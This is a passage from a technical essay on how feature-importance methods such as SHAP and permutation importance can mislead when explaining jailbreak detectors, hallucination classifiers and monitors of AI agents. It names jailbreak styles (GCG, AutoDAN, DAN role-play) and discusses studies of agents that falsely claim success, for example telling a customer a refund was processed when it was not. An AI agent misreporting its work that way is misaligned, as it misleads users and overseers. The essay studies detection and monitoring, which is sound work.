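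This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the SHAP value and the slope at a chosen point have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of several real datasets and tested whether attribution scores revealed the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. On simple tables, the model's slope and other local methods could do better, but on images every method did about as poorly.

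The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which SHAP identifies the coefficients correctly. Decision trees do not strictly meet its second assumption either, because their predictions change in steps, but a tree could produce the one-feature detector above. The theorem also does not show that SHAP calculates its own values incorrectly. SHAP divides the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, while a user who wants to get a prompt unblocked needs to know what happens if they change it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing this directly by running the model on many changed versions of the case. When only one feature is changed, this amounts to drawing an ICE curve near its real value.

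### When the relevant feature gets nothing

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares SHAP with rule-based explanations, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. The paper shows that even exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one.

For example, an invented detector might give every long prompt a score of 0.3, short prompts with high perplexity 0.4, and short prompts with low perplexity 0. If all four combinations of length and perplexity are equally common, the average score is 0.25. For a long prompt with high perplexity, length alone guarantees the score of 0.3, so a rule explaining the score would mention only length. But length has a Shapley value of zero, and perplexity gets the entire 0.05 difference from the average. This is because length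 raises the average from 0.25 to 0.3 if it is added first and lowers it from 0.35 to 0.3 if it is added second, so its two contributions cancel.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of features. How much this matters depends on the question. Someone appealing a decision may want the facts that guaranteed it, but SHAP instead compares the prompt with a population in which perplexity does affect the decision.

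### Words as features

To apply SHAP to text, analysts treat each word or token as a feature and hide some of them from the classifier by deleting them or replacing them with blanks or a special mask token. A 40-word prompt has about a trillion possible subsets of words, and nearly all are fragments that no user would write.

Suppose a guard model gives the harmless question "How do I kill a process?" a harm score of 0.05. The score rises to 0.9 if "process" is hidden, and to 0.1 if "kill" or both words are hidden. If we keep the other words fixed, the Shapley value is +0.375 for "kill" and −0.425 for "process". These values are large almost entirely because of the 0.9 score, which is for a fragment the user never wrote. They show that "process" offsets "kill", but a tool that highlights only words with positive values would mark "kill" as dangerous in a prompt the model scores as safe.

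Running SHAP on a large language model also takes many queries. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, used language models to classify financial records and needed about 440 calls to explain one case with 21 features. They estimate that Kernel SHAP would have needed about 2,200. Asking the models for their reasons takes fewer queries, but the answers often disagreed with SHAP. When the models also had to give a rationale, they named the same direction of effect as SHAP for 29% to 57% of the features, depending on the model. Guessing among the three options would give 33%.

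Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that random variation in a model's output also means the contributions may not add up to the total, because the same fragment can get a different answer each time. Storing the first answer for each fragment and reusing it restores the sum, but the explanation then depends on which answers the model happened to give. For a guard model, using the probability of the verdict's first token instead of a sampled verdict avoids most of this variation.

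### SHAP against a guardrail that marks its own words

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a guardrail called LEG to label a prompt as safe or unsafe and, at the same time, mark the words that justify the label. They compared its markings with those of SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model to many altered versions of a prompt. To apply SHAP and LIME, they trained a separate prompt classifier from the same language model as LEG, then marked every word whose SHAP or LIME score passed a tuned threshold. They also compared LEG with a model trained only to label words.

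The table gives the F1 score for unsafe words, which combines the share of marked words that are correct with the share of correct words that are marked. The results are for the larger models, each tested on the dataset it was trained on.

| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Word classifier | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
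| LEG | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |

SHAP may still describe the classifier accurately despite these numbers. Islam and Surdeanu had the language model GPT-4o-mini choose the "correct" words, meaning those that made each prompt safe or unsafe. LEG and the word classifier learned from such labels, while SHAP used them only to set its threshold. If a classifier had learned to flag prompts because of a harmless word such as "hypothetically", a faithful explanation would mark that word and lose points for it. The labels are also debatable, since one expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each dataset and agreement with GPT-4o-mini was between 0.44 and 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

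A second test checked whether LEG's prompt label depends on the words it marks. On AEGIS2.0, hiding the highest-ranked unsafe word lowered the F1 score of the larger model's prompt labels from 87.8 to 66.1, and hiding three lowered it to 37.8. On WildGuardMix, hiding three words lowered it only from 88.0 to 77.7. Islam and Surdeanu did not repeat the test with the words SHAP picked, or with random words, so the results don't show which method is more faithful. Hiding words can also make a prompt harmless while the dataset still labels it "unsafe", so F1 can fall even when the classifier is right to change its answer.

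### Explaining a guardrail that votes

Some defences against jailbreaks classify many shortened versions of a prompt, each with a random selection of words removed, and combine the results. Explaining such an ensemble with ordinary SHAP can take over a million queries, because each of a thousand altered prompts needs its own thousand shortened versions. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, reuse the results that the defence has already computed. For a prompt of $d$ words, the importance of word $i$ is

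$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{d}\,\Pr(\text{a shortened version gets the final label}\mid\text{it contains word }i)$$

The scores add up to the share of shortened versions that got the final label. Wang and Jia prove that the scores also rank the words in the same order as the ensemble's exact Shapley values do. Computing the scores takes about 0.03 seconds once the defence has run.

Wang and Jia measured faithfulness as the share of texts whose label changes after deleting the most important words. On IMDb film reviews, deleting the top 10% of words changed 60% of the labels with EnsembleSHAP and 30% with Shapley values. The gap was smaller for shorter film reviews (36.5% and 32%) and for news articles (17.5% and 15%).

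Wang and Jia also ran a test closer to safety work, using the language model Vicuna-7B and 100 prompts from each of three kinds of jailbreak. When the defence judged a prompt harmful, they checked how many of the ten top-ranked words belonged to the harmful request hidden in it.

| Jailbreak | Shapley values | LIME | EnsembleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (adds an optimised string) | 65.1% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
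| AutoDAN (generates a fluent disguise) | 30.6% | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| DAN (uses a role-play script) | 13.7% | 33.2% | 37.8% |

Both comparisons put Shapley values at a disadvantage. Wang and Jia calculated them for the underlying model, not the ensemble whose decisions they tested, to keep the computation manageable. EnsembleSHAP ranks words exactly as the ensemble's own Shapley values would, so its better results are not evidence against Shapley values in general. They do suggest that an auditor should explain the complete system that blocks the prompt, including any voting over the model's outputs. In the jailbreak test, Wang and Jia also assume that the defence reacted to the harmful request, but it may have reacted to the disguise.

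An attacker may try to change a classifier's decision while keeping the changed words out of the explanation. For ensembles of this kind, Wang and Jia prove a lower limit on how many of the changed words must appear among the top-ranked words if the decision changes. The guarantee is stronger when the attacker changes fewer words and when the explanation lists more words.

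## What drives classifiers of harmful prompts and false answers?

In a simulation, researchers can check an importance ranking against the coefficients they chose, but nobody knows the correct ranking for a real safety classifier. A published finding deserves more trust if it still holds when researchers retrain the model without a feature, group overlapping features, or test on data from new sources. Few of the studies below did much of this.

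### Jailbreaks in simulated patient interviews

Medical students practise interviewing simulated patients on the training platform 2-Sigma, and some try to push the underlying language model off task. In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) built a detector for these attempts from 2,302 prompts in 158 conversations. Two annotators labelled each prompt as a jailbreak or not, and six rated it on four traits.

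The detector has two layers. In the first, small language models use the text to predict the average human rating for each of four traits. The second layer uses these predicted ratings to classify the prompt. The $R^2$ in the table measures how well the first layer predicts each rating.

| Trait | Levels on the rating scale | $R^2$ of predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 3 | 0.59 |
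| Medical relevance | 3 | 0.60 |
| Ethical behaviour | 5 | 0.50 |
| Contextual distraction | 4 | 0.61 |

Nguyen and colleagues compared seven models for the second layer on 281 prompts from 11 held-out conversations. A random forest had an accuracy of 0.900 and logistic regression 0.890, a difference of three prompts. Logistic regression caught two more of the 61 jailbreaks but raised five more false alarms. In cross-validation on the other conversations, it scored slightly higher than the forest (0.913 to 0.908). A detector that never flagged anything would have been right on 78% of the held-out prompts.

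Nguyen and colleagues call the detector interpretable but report no importance scores. Their results show that the four ratings together predict the labels, but not which ratings matter most. Since logistic regression does about as well as the forest, the simplest solution is to use it and compare its four coefficients, each multiplied by the standard deviation of its rating. The model's effects add up in log-odds, so it has no interactions on that scale.

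Four features form only 15 combinations, so an auditor could explain the forest by retraining the second layer on each one. This would give a LOCO score for each trait and each pair, among other results. Pairs matter because the ratings probably overlap. For example, a student who starts joking with the patient becomes less professional, less relevant and more distracting at once. The bias towards features with many values should be small because all four predicted ratings are continuous. It could return in a forest trained on the human ratings, because the average of six ratings can take up to 25 values on the five-level ethics scale but only 13 on the three-level scales.

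Nguyen and colleagues define a jailbreak as a decline in professionalism, relevance, ethical behaviour or contextual alignment, so high importance scores for these traits would partly reflect that definition. A trait can also rank low because the first layer predicts it poorly, and ethical behaviour has the lowest $R^2$. The forest's accuracy rises from 0.900 to 0.929 when it uses human ratings instead of predicted ones. Computing the importance scores with both sets of ratings would show whether prediction errors change the ranking.

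The held-out conversations include only 61 jailbreaks, so changing the decision on one of them moves recall by 1.6 percentage points. Cross-validation over all 158 conversations would give steadier scores, as long as the auditor retrains both layers for each fold. Otherwise the first layer would rate prompts it was trained on.

A ranking of four traits also can't show that a fifth is missing. The detector missed "Listen to his forehead", an instruction that is polite and sounds medical but makes no clinical sense. None of the four ratings measures whether an instruction is medically valid.

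### Prompt length and recovery from false premises

Prompt length has the highest importance in *PHRBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that tests how language models deal with false statements in their input. It has 460 questions on chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, and pairs each with one true statement and several false ones. For example, a question about how dry heat kills microorganisms comes with the claim that dry heat freezes their internal fluids. A model recovers if it rejects the false claim and answers correctly. Of the 18 models tested, 11 recovered in fewer than 10% of their responses.

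The researchers trained gradient-boosted trees to predict how likely a prompt is to lead to recovery, using 24 features of the prompt. A model that ignores the false claim and answers correctly does not count as having recovered, so predicting recovery is different from predicting a correct answer. On 647 test prompts, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.847. The researchers kept all versions of a question together in either the training or the test data, so none of the test questions appeared in training.

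Each feature's importance is its mean absolute SHAP value as a share of the total for all features. Total prompt length accounts for 20.75%, followed by the length of the answer options (8.78%) and the length of the question (8.76%). The table gives the total share for each type of feature.

| Type of feature | Number of features | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths (question, false statement, answer options, total) | 4 | 41.7% |
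| Counts of entities, dependencies, negations and conditions | 4 | 17.7% |
| Ratings of how the false statement relates to the task | 9 | 20.0% |
| Others, such as task format and calculation complexity | 7 | 20.6% |

Total prompt length is the sum of the other three lengths. The trees could make much the same predictions from the total or from its parts, and SHAP would assign importance to whichever they used. The total is more efficient to use because one split on it separates long prompts from short ones. The parts would need several splits, and each tree in this model is only three splits deep. The overlap between these features can therefore explain why the total ranks so far above its parts.

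Overlap doesn't explain why length as a whole is scored as so important. The mean absolute SHAP values of the four lengths add up to 0.122. If we instead added the four SHAP values for each prompt before taking the absolute value, the average could not exceed 0.122, but it could be much lower if the lengths often push the prediction in opposite directions. We can't tell from the published scores whether they do.

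Length could owe part of its importance to having many distinct values, whereas each of the nine ratings takes only four. Lengths can also work like the source ID in the invented detector. The predictor's data contain 3,234 prompts built from at most 460 questions, an average of at least seven per question. All versions of a question have the same question length and answer options, so a few splits on length can isolate a single question. The trees can then learn how often models recover on that question. Requiring at least three prompts in each leaf does not prevent this.

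Memorising questions does not raise the AUROC, because the test questions are new. It can still affect the SHAP values, because they are calculated without the labels.

Length may also reveal the type of task. The questions come from eight existing benchmarks. Some contain multiple-choice questions and others programming problems, which probably differ in length. Splitting the data by question puts the same benchmarks in both the training and test sets, so a predictor that used length to identify the benchmark would do well on both.

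*PHRBENCH* reports no check for overlap between features or for the number of distinct values. It interprets the weak interactions between features as a sign that they capture largely complementary information, but features can overlap without interacting. A model that adds the effects of two identical columns has no interaction between them, even though the second contains no new information. The paper does warn against reading the SHAP values as causal effects.

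Retraining without total length, and then without all four lengths, would show how much the predictor's performance depends on them. Leaving out one benchmark at a time would test whether length stands in for the type of task. The researchers could measure the effect of memorised questions by adding, as a feature, a random number that stays the same for every version of a question, and then checking its SHAP importance.

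Until someone runs these tests, total length ranking first is weak evidence about what helps models recover. The scores of two ratings are more convincing, because the bias towards features with many values works against them. How much the false statement violates a rule of the field ranks fifth, with 7.4%, and how much the error is confined to one identifiable claim ranks seventh, with 7.2%. The AUROC on new questions is still evidence that the 24 features together predict recovery.

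### The demands of a question

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) followed their ranking with the kind of retraining missing from the study of prompt length. Their dataset, ADeLe, contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A language model rated each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of formal sciences. A nineteenth feature, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and is highest for open-ended questions that nobody could answer by chance. The researchers then trained a random forest for each of 15 language models to predict from these features whether the model would answer correctly.

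The importance measure is scikit-learn's permutation importance, averaged over the 15 forests. No feature scored below 0.02. Zhou and colleagues kept the six highest, cutting the list where the scores levelled off:

- recognising what one does and doesn't know
- unguessability
- knowledge of formal sciences
- forming concepts and abstractions
- logical reasoning
- identifying relevant information

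They retrained the forests on these six features and on several other feature sets. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate language models.

| Features | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Six highest | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| 11 broader demands | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Unguessability, atypicality and volume only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
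| All except those three | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Word embeddings instead of demands | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

Keeping six features lowers performance by 0.028 on familiar tasks and by only 0.005 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, six features did better than 19 on new benchmarks (0.737 versus 0.710), which suggests that some of the other features led the forest to learn patterns specific to the training benchmarks.

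Atypicality measures how unusual a question is, and volume measures how much work it contains. These two features and unguessability describe a question's format and familiarity more than the abilities it requires. The three alone reach an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks, but removing them from the full set lowers the AUROC by only 0.012, so most of their information must also be available from the other 16 features. Zhou and colleagues also report moderate correlations among the demands. Because of this overlap, a forest can rely heavily on unguessability even though one retrained without it could perform almost as well.

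The exact order of the demands is therefore uncertain. Zhou and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's importance and the strength of its own correlation with success. This agreement doesn't rule out stand-ins, which can score high on both measures. The researchers also didn't test other sets of six demands, such as a random set. If the demands overlap enough, many sets of six might perform about as well.

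The number of distinct values is less of a concern here than in the study of prompt length. The 18 demands share the same scale, so none has an advantage. Unguessability has a finer scale, which could inflate its score on training data, but the test with three features shows that it and the other two features help on questions outside the training data.

The finding that a small set of demands carries most of the predictive information still holds, because retraining confirmed it on new tasks and new benchmarks. Logistic regression on all 19 features had an AUROC of 0.801 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.839 for the forest. Unlike the clinical ratings, the demands therefore seem to have curved effects or interactions. An auditor should draw ICE curves before describing any demand's effect with a single number.

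Volume, the demand closest to prompt length, is not among the six. This does not refute the finding about length, which concerned a different outcome, recovery after a false premise. But it is a reason not to assume that length matters most for wrong answers generally.

### Uncertainty and disagreement in medical answers

Other classifiers look at the answer itself and search for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact. CHECK, a system that Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, includes a classifier that looks for signs of uncertainty. It runs five language models over a finished answer and records the probability that each one gives to the possible next tokens. Two of the resulting quantities are the entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

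$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Entropy measures a model's uncertainty and is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The divergence is high when two models give very different probabilities to the same tokens, so it measures their disagreement. The classifier also uses the rank of the token that actually appears and the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens. It summarises each quantity over the whole answer by its mean, variance and three other statistics. Computing all of this for five models and their ten pairs would produce 1,350 features. A random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a logistic regression each make a prediction from the features, and a second logistic regression combines their predictions.

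The AUROC was 0.95 on 454 test answers about clinical trials. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues report that measures of uncertainty and measures of disagreement were the two most important groups of features. They interpret uncertainty as a sign that a model has low confidence, and disagreement as a sign that one model assigns high confidence to a claim but the others don't. They don't name the importance measure, which matters for a combined classifier because a score taken from the random forest alone would not describe the final prediction.

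The features overlap heavily. Entropy depends on the same token probabilities that the classifier also receives, and similar language models will often be uncertain about the same words. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which replaces correlated features with a few weighted sums that capture as much of the variation as possible. Two such sums captured 47% of it. Because the features overlap this much, the importance rank of any single feature means little. It would be more informative to shuffle all the uncertainty features together, then all the disagreement features. Cardinality is less of a problem because nearly all the features are continuous.

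A larger problem is that almost all the hallucinations in the training data were answers the model gave when it saw only the title of a clinical trial. The researchers had Llama 3.3 answer some questions from a good summary of the trial and others from the title alone, then combined the two sets of answers. With the summary, 97% of its answers were factual and 0.3% were hallucinations. With the title, 38% were factual and 31% were hallucinations, and most of the rest were impossible to confirm or refute from the database.

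Suppose a classifier only recognised which condition an answer came from and flagged every answer based on a title. At these rates, and with equal numbers of answers from both conditions, it would catch 99% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag 28% of the factual answers, for an AUROC of about 0.85. The reported 0.95 is clearly higher, but the importance scores can't show whether a feature detects falsehood or a missing summary.

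Results on a second dataset make it less likely that the shortcut fully explains the classifier's performance. The same classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 on 140 paragraphs about diseases, where GPT-4o had written both the true and the false versions. That dataset doesn't have the difference between titles and summaries, although deliberately falsified text may have its own unusual wording. On single claims, the AUROC was 0.90 for the clinical trials and 0.76 for the diseases.

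This transfer reasonably supports the broad finding that uncertainty and disagreement help to detect false medical answers. It is still unclear which of the two groups of features matters more. Retraining the classifier on each group alone and testing it on answers that all came from the same kind of context could settle this.

### Redundant features and the position of a claim

*HALLUSHIFT++* (Nath, Basu and colleagues, 2025) detects false statements in language models' descriptions of images. It uses 74 features derived from the model's internal activity and the text it produces. Some of these features are fully determined by others. For example, one feature is the similarity $c$ between the model's early and late layers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another is $1-c$. The shares of distinct and repeated tokens in a description also always add up to 1.

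As with the duplicate length columns described earlier, each column in such a pair can look less important than a single column would, and both have a LOCO score of zero. Shuffling one of them also creates impossible cases, such as a similarity of 0.9 with a dissimilarity of 0.7. Dropping one column from each exact pair before training would avoid both problems without losing information.

Other features overlap less obviously. One averages the highest probability the model gives any candidate for each token, and another averages the reciprocals of those probabilities. A description that scores high on the first will usually score low on the second, so an analyst should treat them as a group too.

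Nath and colleagues also divide each description into short pieces, such as an object or an object with its colour, and add three features of these pieces. One is a piece's relative position in the description, so the fifth of ten pieces gets a value of 0.5. Position could predict errors well if models tend to make more of them towards the end, but it does not help distinguish a true claim from a false one at the same point.

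Suppose 5% of the claims in the first half of descriptions are false and 25% of those in the second half. A detector that flagged every claim in the second half would have an AUROC of about 0.70 without examining any claim. Position would have high permutation importance, even on held-out data. That score would correctly reflect what the detector uses, but a reader might still conclude that the detector recognises falsehood. An auditor can test this by comparing true and false claims from the same part of the description, where position can't help.

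HalluShift++ distinguishes false objects, false attributes and false relations. A piece that names an object is usually shorter than one that relates two objects, so the number of words in a piece can help to identify the type of a possible error. This would raise the importance score of word count for the whole four-way classification, even if word count gave no information about whether the claim was true. Separate scores for each type of piece would avoid the problem.

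EigenTrack also retrains its hallucination detector, which uses statistics of a language model's activations, on sets of three features. Retraining shows which small sets are sufficient. It also reveals redundant features, since adding $1-c$ to a set that already contains $c$ doesn't improve the detector. But a successful set of three doesn't show that the full detector relies on those features. The number of possible sets also grows quickly, from 2,024 for 24 features to 64,824 for 74.

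### Forests on embeddings and activations

NVIDIA's NemoGuard JailbreakDetect applies a random forest to a prompt's embedding, and AlignTree applies one to signals from a language model's activations. All the importance methods for forests work on such inputs, but they rank coordinates that people usually can't interpret.

The coordinates are also partly arbitrary. Rotating all embeddings in the same way changes the coordinates but preserves the distances and angles between texts, so the embeddings remain just as useful for comparing prompts. A forest splits on one coordinate at a time, so training it on the rotated embeddings would produce a different importance ranking. Neither ranking would better describe what makes a prompt a jailbreak.

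Importance can also be spread across so many features that none stands out, even when the detector uses a single concept that a person could easily understand. Suppose a linear detector relies only on whether a prompt uses role-play, and the embedding represents role-play as an equally weighted sum of 768 uncorrelated coordinates. Each coordinate then has 1/768 of the total permutation importance, or about 0.13%.

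An auditor can learn more by relating the forest's scores to named features from outside the model. For example, an additive surrogate could predict the scores from prompt length, perplexity and a rating of role-play. A high $R^2$ would not prove that the forest uses these features, since other properties of the text may vary with them. Removing the role-play from prompts while keeping the request the same would directly test whether role-play affects the scores.

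A classifier can be tested on new sources even if no one can name its input coordinates. Zhou and colleagues trained random forests on averaged word embeddings of the same questions they had rated for demands. On familiar tasks, the embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.805, not far below the ratings' 0.839. On new benchmarks, the embeddings' AUROC fell to 0.480, slightly worse than chance, while the ratings still reached 0.747. The drop was largest for Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, the AUROC went from 0.852 to 0.398, so the forest usually gave a higher chance of success to questions that GPT-4o got wrong than to questions it got right. The coordinates that had helped on familiar tasks were now misleading, and an importance ranking computed on those tasks would not have revealed this.

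## What drives monitors that predict failure in AI agents?

A monitor for an AI agent reads the log of a run and estimates whether the run has failed or will fail. The log contains the user's request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Runs differ in length, so developers summarise each log as a fixed list of features. These features often reveal which task the agent was working on, and some tasks fail far more often than others. An importance ranking can therefore reflect differences between tasks, which readers may mistake for differences in the agent's behaviour.

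### Turning a run into features

The simplest features are counts and shares. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) describes each run with 12 numbers, including the number of steps, the average message length, the share of steps that edit a file and the share that contain an error. Others measure repetition. If an agent sends the same failed edit six times in a row and four other messages that are all different, its longest repetition is 6 and its share of distinct messages is 0.5 (five of ten). Gradient-boosted trees trained on these features predicted whether 9,191 attempts to fix software bugs would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.690.

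Other monitors count words. TF-IDF, a common weighting, gives a word a high value if it occurs often in one log but in few others. Pairs of neighbouring words can also be features, which preserves a little of the word order. The same technique works on tool calls if each call is treated as a word, so a pair such as "open the shopping cart, then send the final report" becomes a feature.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 517 features to stop benchmark runs once their outcome seems clear. The features include how many steps have passed since the last edit, whether the agent has submitted without testing, and summaries of the text. Some describe only the task, such as the wording of the request and the size of the reference solution, so they are the same for every attempt.

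### False success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies what it calls false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it did not. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no refund.

Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Of 9,876 runs by eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's closing message for phrases like "successfully" and "has been", which counted as claims of success, and phrases like "I cannot", which counted as admissions of failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases with both kinds of phrase or neither. Human labels agreed with the search on 91.5% of 200 cases. Nearly half of the failures in the airline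 and retail tasks were false successes, compared with 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents work in apps for email, payments and shopping. At the end of a run, the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database, so the labels do not depend on how the agent words its messages. Advani used 1,879 failed runs with such a report, and the agent had claimed success in 1,425 of them.

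For tau2-bench, the features were words and word pairs from the closing message, and for AppWorld they were tool calls. The table gives the AUROC of gradient-boosted trees.

| Test data | tau2-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of the runs | 0.940 | 0.972 |
| Runs by unseen models | 0.913 | 0.856 |
| Runs on unseen tasks | 0.825 | 0.953 |
| Airline after training on retail, or the reverse | 0.665 | – |

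Language models that read the logs and judged whether the agent had finished did much worse. The best of them reached 0.640 on tau2-bench and 0.537 on AppWorld.

The AppWorld detector's score of 0.953 does not show that it can tell false successes from true ones, because the AppWorld data contain no true successes. It separates false successes from failures that the agent reported honestly, which an operator can already do by reading the status the agent wrote. That task is easier and less useful than the one on tau2-bench, where the detector does what an operator needs and separates false successes from true ones.

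### Which phrases does the detector use?

Advani ranks the tau2-bench features by gain, which is how much the splits on each feature reduce training loss. "Has been" ranks first, "successfully" second and "I cannot" sixth. Gain does not show whether a feature counts for or against a prediction of false success, but "I cannot" must count against it, because the labelling rule does not allow a message with that phrase to be labelled a false success.

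The labelling rule also makes the claim phrases useful to a detector, because it requires every false success to contain one but doesn't require this of true successes. If 60% of true successes contained a claim phrase, a detector that only checked for such a phrase would have an AUROC of 0.70, without any information about whether the claim was true. The phrases could therefore rank high even if agents worded true and false claims in the same way.

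To test for this, Advani retrained the detector without 30 features, and its AUROC on the random split fell only from 0.940 to 0.939. The main text describes the removed features as the top 30 words that triggered the labels, while the appendix describes them as the 30 features with the highest gain. These are probably the same test, since both passages report a change of 0.001 and most of the 30 highest-ranked features are labelling phrases, but the paper does not confirm this.

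The appendix has a second discrepancy. It states that 1,859 features have non-zero importance and that the top 30 hold 22% of the total, but the 30 values it lists add up to about 50%. Importance is either widely spread or fairly concentrated, depending on which figure is right.

The retraining result shows that other features can replace the 30 that were removed. If the detector loses "has been", it can still use "been updated" or "your refund". So "successfully" can rank high without being decisive. The small drop in AUROC does not show that the original detector ignored the 30 features. It also leaves open whether the detector depends on the labelling phrases as a group, because many variants of those phrases remain after the 30 features are removed.

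Training on the log without its closing message is a stronger control, since the labels came from that message. Advani reports an AUROC of 0.924 without the closing message and 0.934 with the closing message alone. However, the rest of the log shows which task the agent was given. Advani does not say which split this test used, but the scores are close to those for the random split, where the training data includes other runs of the same task.

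In another test, a language model rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success, and the existing detector flagged 10 of the rewritten runs. By the paper's own definition, a failed run that claims success is a false success, so the detector was right about these 10 and missed the other 40. Advani instead presents the 10 as evidence that rewriting can fool the detector. Confident wording was evidently not enough to get a run flagged, which the importance ranking could not have shown.

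Shi and colleagues found redundancy between whole groups of features, so testing only one group at a time would have made each look unimportant. Their system stopped 34.8% of runs early on a benchmark of software bugs. Removing any one of its five groups of behavioural features and retraining changed this share by at most 0.5 percentage points, but removing all five reduced it to 23.4%.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

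A monitor can predict many failures just by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two real software tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the easy task nine times and the hard one once. A predictor that has no access to the runs gives every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9.

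There are ten failures and ten successes in total, which makes 100 pairs of a failure and a success:

- In 81 pairs, the failure is from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In one pair it is the other way round, and the predictor is wrong.
- In 18 pairs, both runs are attempts at the same task and have the same score. Ties count as half.

The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, because the predictor cannot tell one attempt from another.

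The AUROC over all runs, or pooled AUROC, is a weighted average. If a unit is one model working on one task, with $F_u$ failed and $S_u$ successful runs, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}},\qquad w=\frac{\sum_u F_uS_u}{\left(\sum_u F_u\right)\left(\sum_u S_u\right)}$$

where $A_{\text{within}}$ compares runs from the same unit, $A_{\text{cross}}$ compares runs from different units, and $w$ is the share of pairs from the same unit. In the example, $w$ is 0.18. It shrinks quickly as tasks are added. With 500 tasks that all had the same mix of outcomes, it would be 1/500, and tasks that always succeed or always fail reduce it further. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93% of the pairs came from different units.

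The table compares pooled and within-task AUROC for several predictors of failure. The Llama runs are 80,036 attempts at coding tasks by three models, and the Qwen runs are 67,074 attempts by one stronger model.

| Predictor | Runs | Pooled | Within task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the unit, run not seen | Llama | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Run features after 2 turns | Llama | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Run features after 5 turns | Llama | 0.686 | 0.543 |
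| Run features after 20 turns | Llama | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Shi and colleagues, before the first step | Qwen | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| Shi and colleagues, at the end of the run | Qwen | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

Runs contain some information about their outcome, but it appears late in the run and is weaker for better agents. In another collection with 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

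Knowing which tasks are hard helps an operator decide where to spend computing time, but deciding whether to stop a run that is under way requires information about that run. In replays of recorded runs from one model under a fixed budget, stopping runs early solved more tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached a threshold between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on the budget.

Testing on unseen tasks doesn't remove the problem, because the difficulty of new tasks is partly predictable. A predictor that used only the bug description and the software project's name had a pooled AUROC of about 0.6 on unseen tasks, but still 0.500 within each task. Advani's 0.825 on unseen tasks could also partly reflect difficulty, and the paper reports no within-task figure. The detector would still be useful for choosing which runs people should review. By flagging 10% of the tau2-bench runs, it caught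 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. But a flag that mainly reflects a hard task is weak evidence of whether a particular customer received a refund.

### How difficulty gets into importance scores

Permutation importance has the same weakness when the analyst shuffles a feature across all runs. Suppose attempts at the easy task above take 10 to 20 steps and attempts at the hard one take 40 to 50, but longer attempts at the same task are no more likely to fail. A model that gives runs of over 30 steps a failure score of 0.9 and all others 0.1 has a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Shuffling step count among all 20 runs lowers the AUROC to 0.50 on average, for an importance of 0.40. An auditor might conclude that long runs are a warning sign, although step count only distinguishes the hard task from the easy one.

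Shuffling step count only among attempts at the same task changes none of the scores, because every attempt at the hard task still has more than 30 steps. The importance is then zero. An auditor could test any feature in this way:

1. Select the tasks that the same agent attempted several times, with at least one success and one failure.
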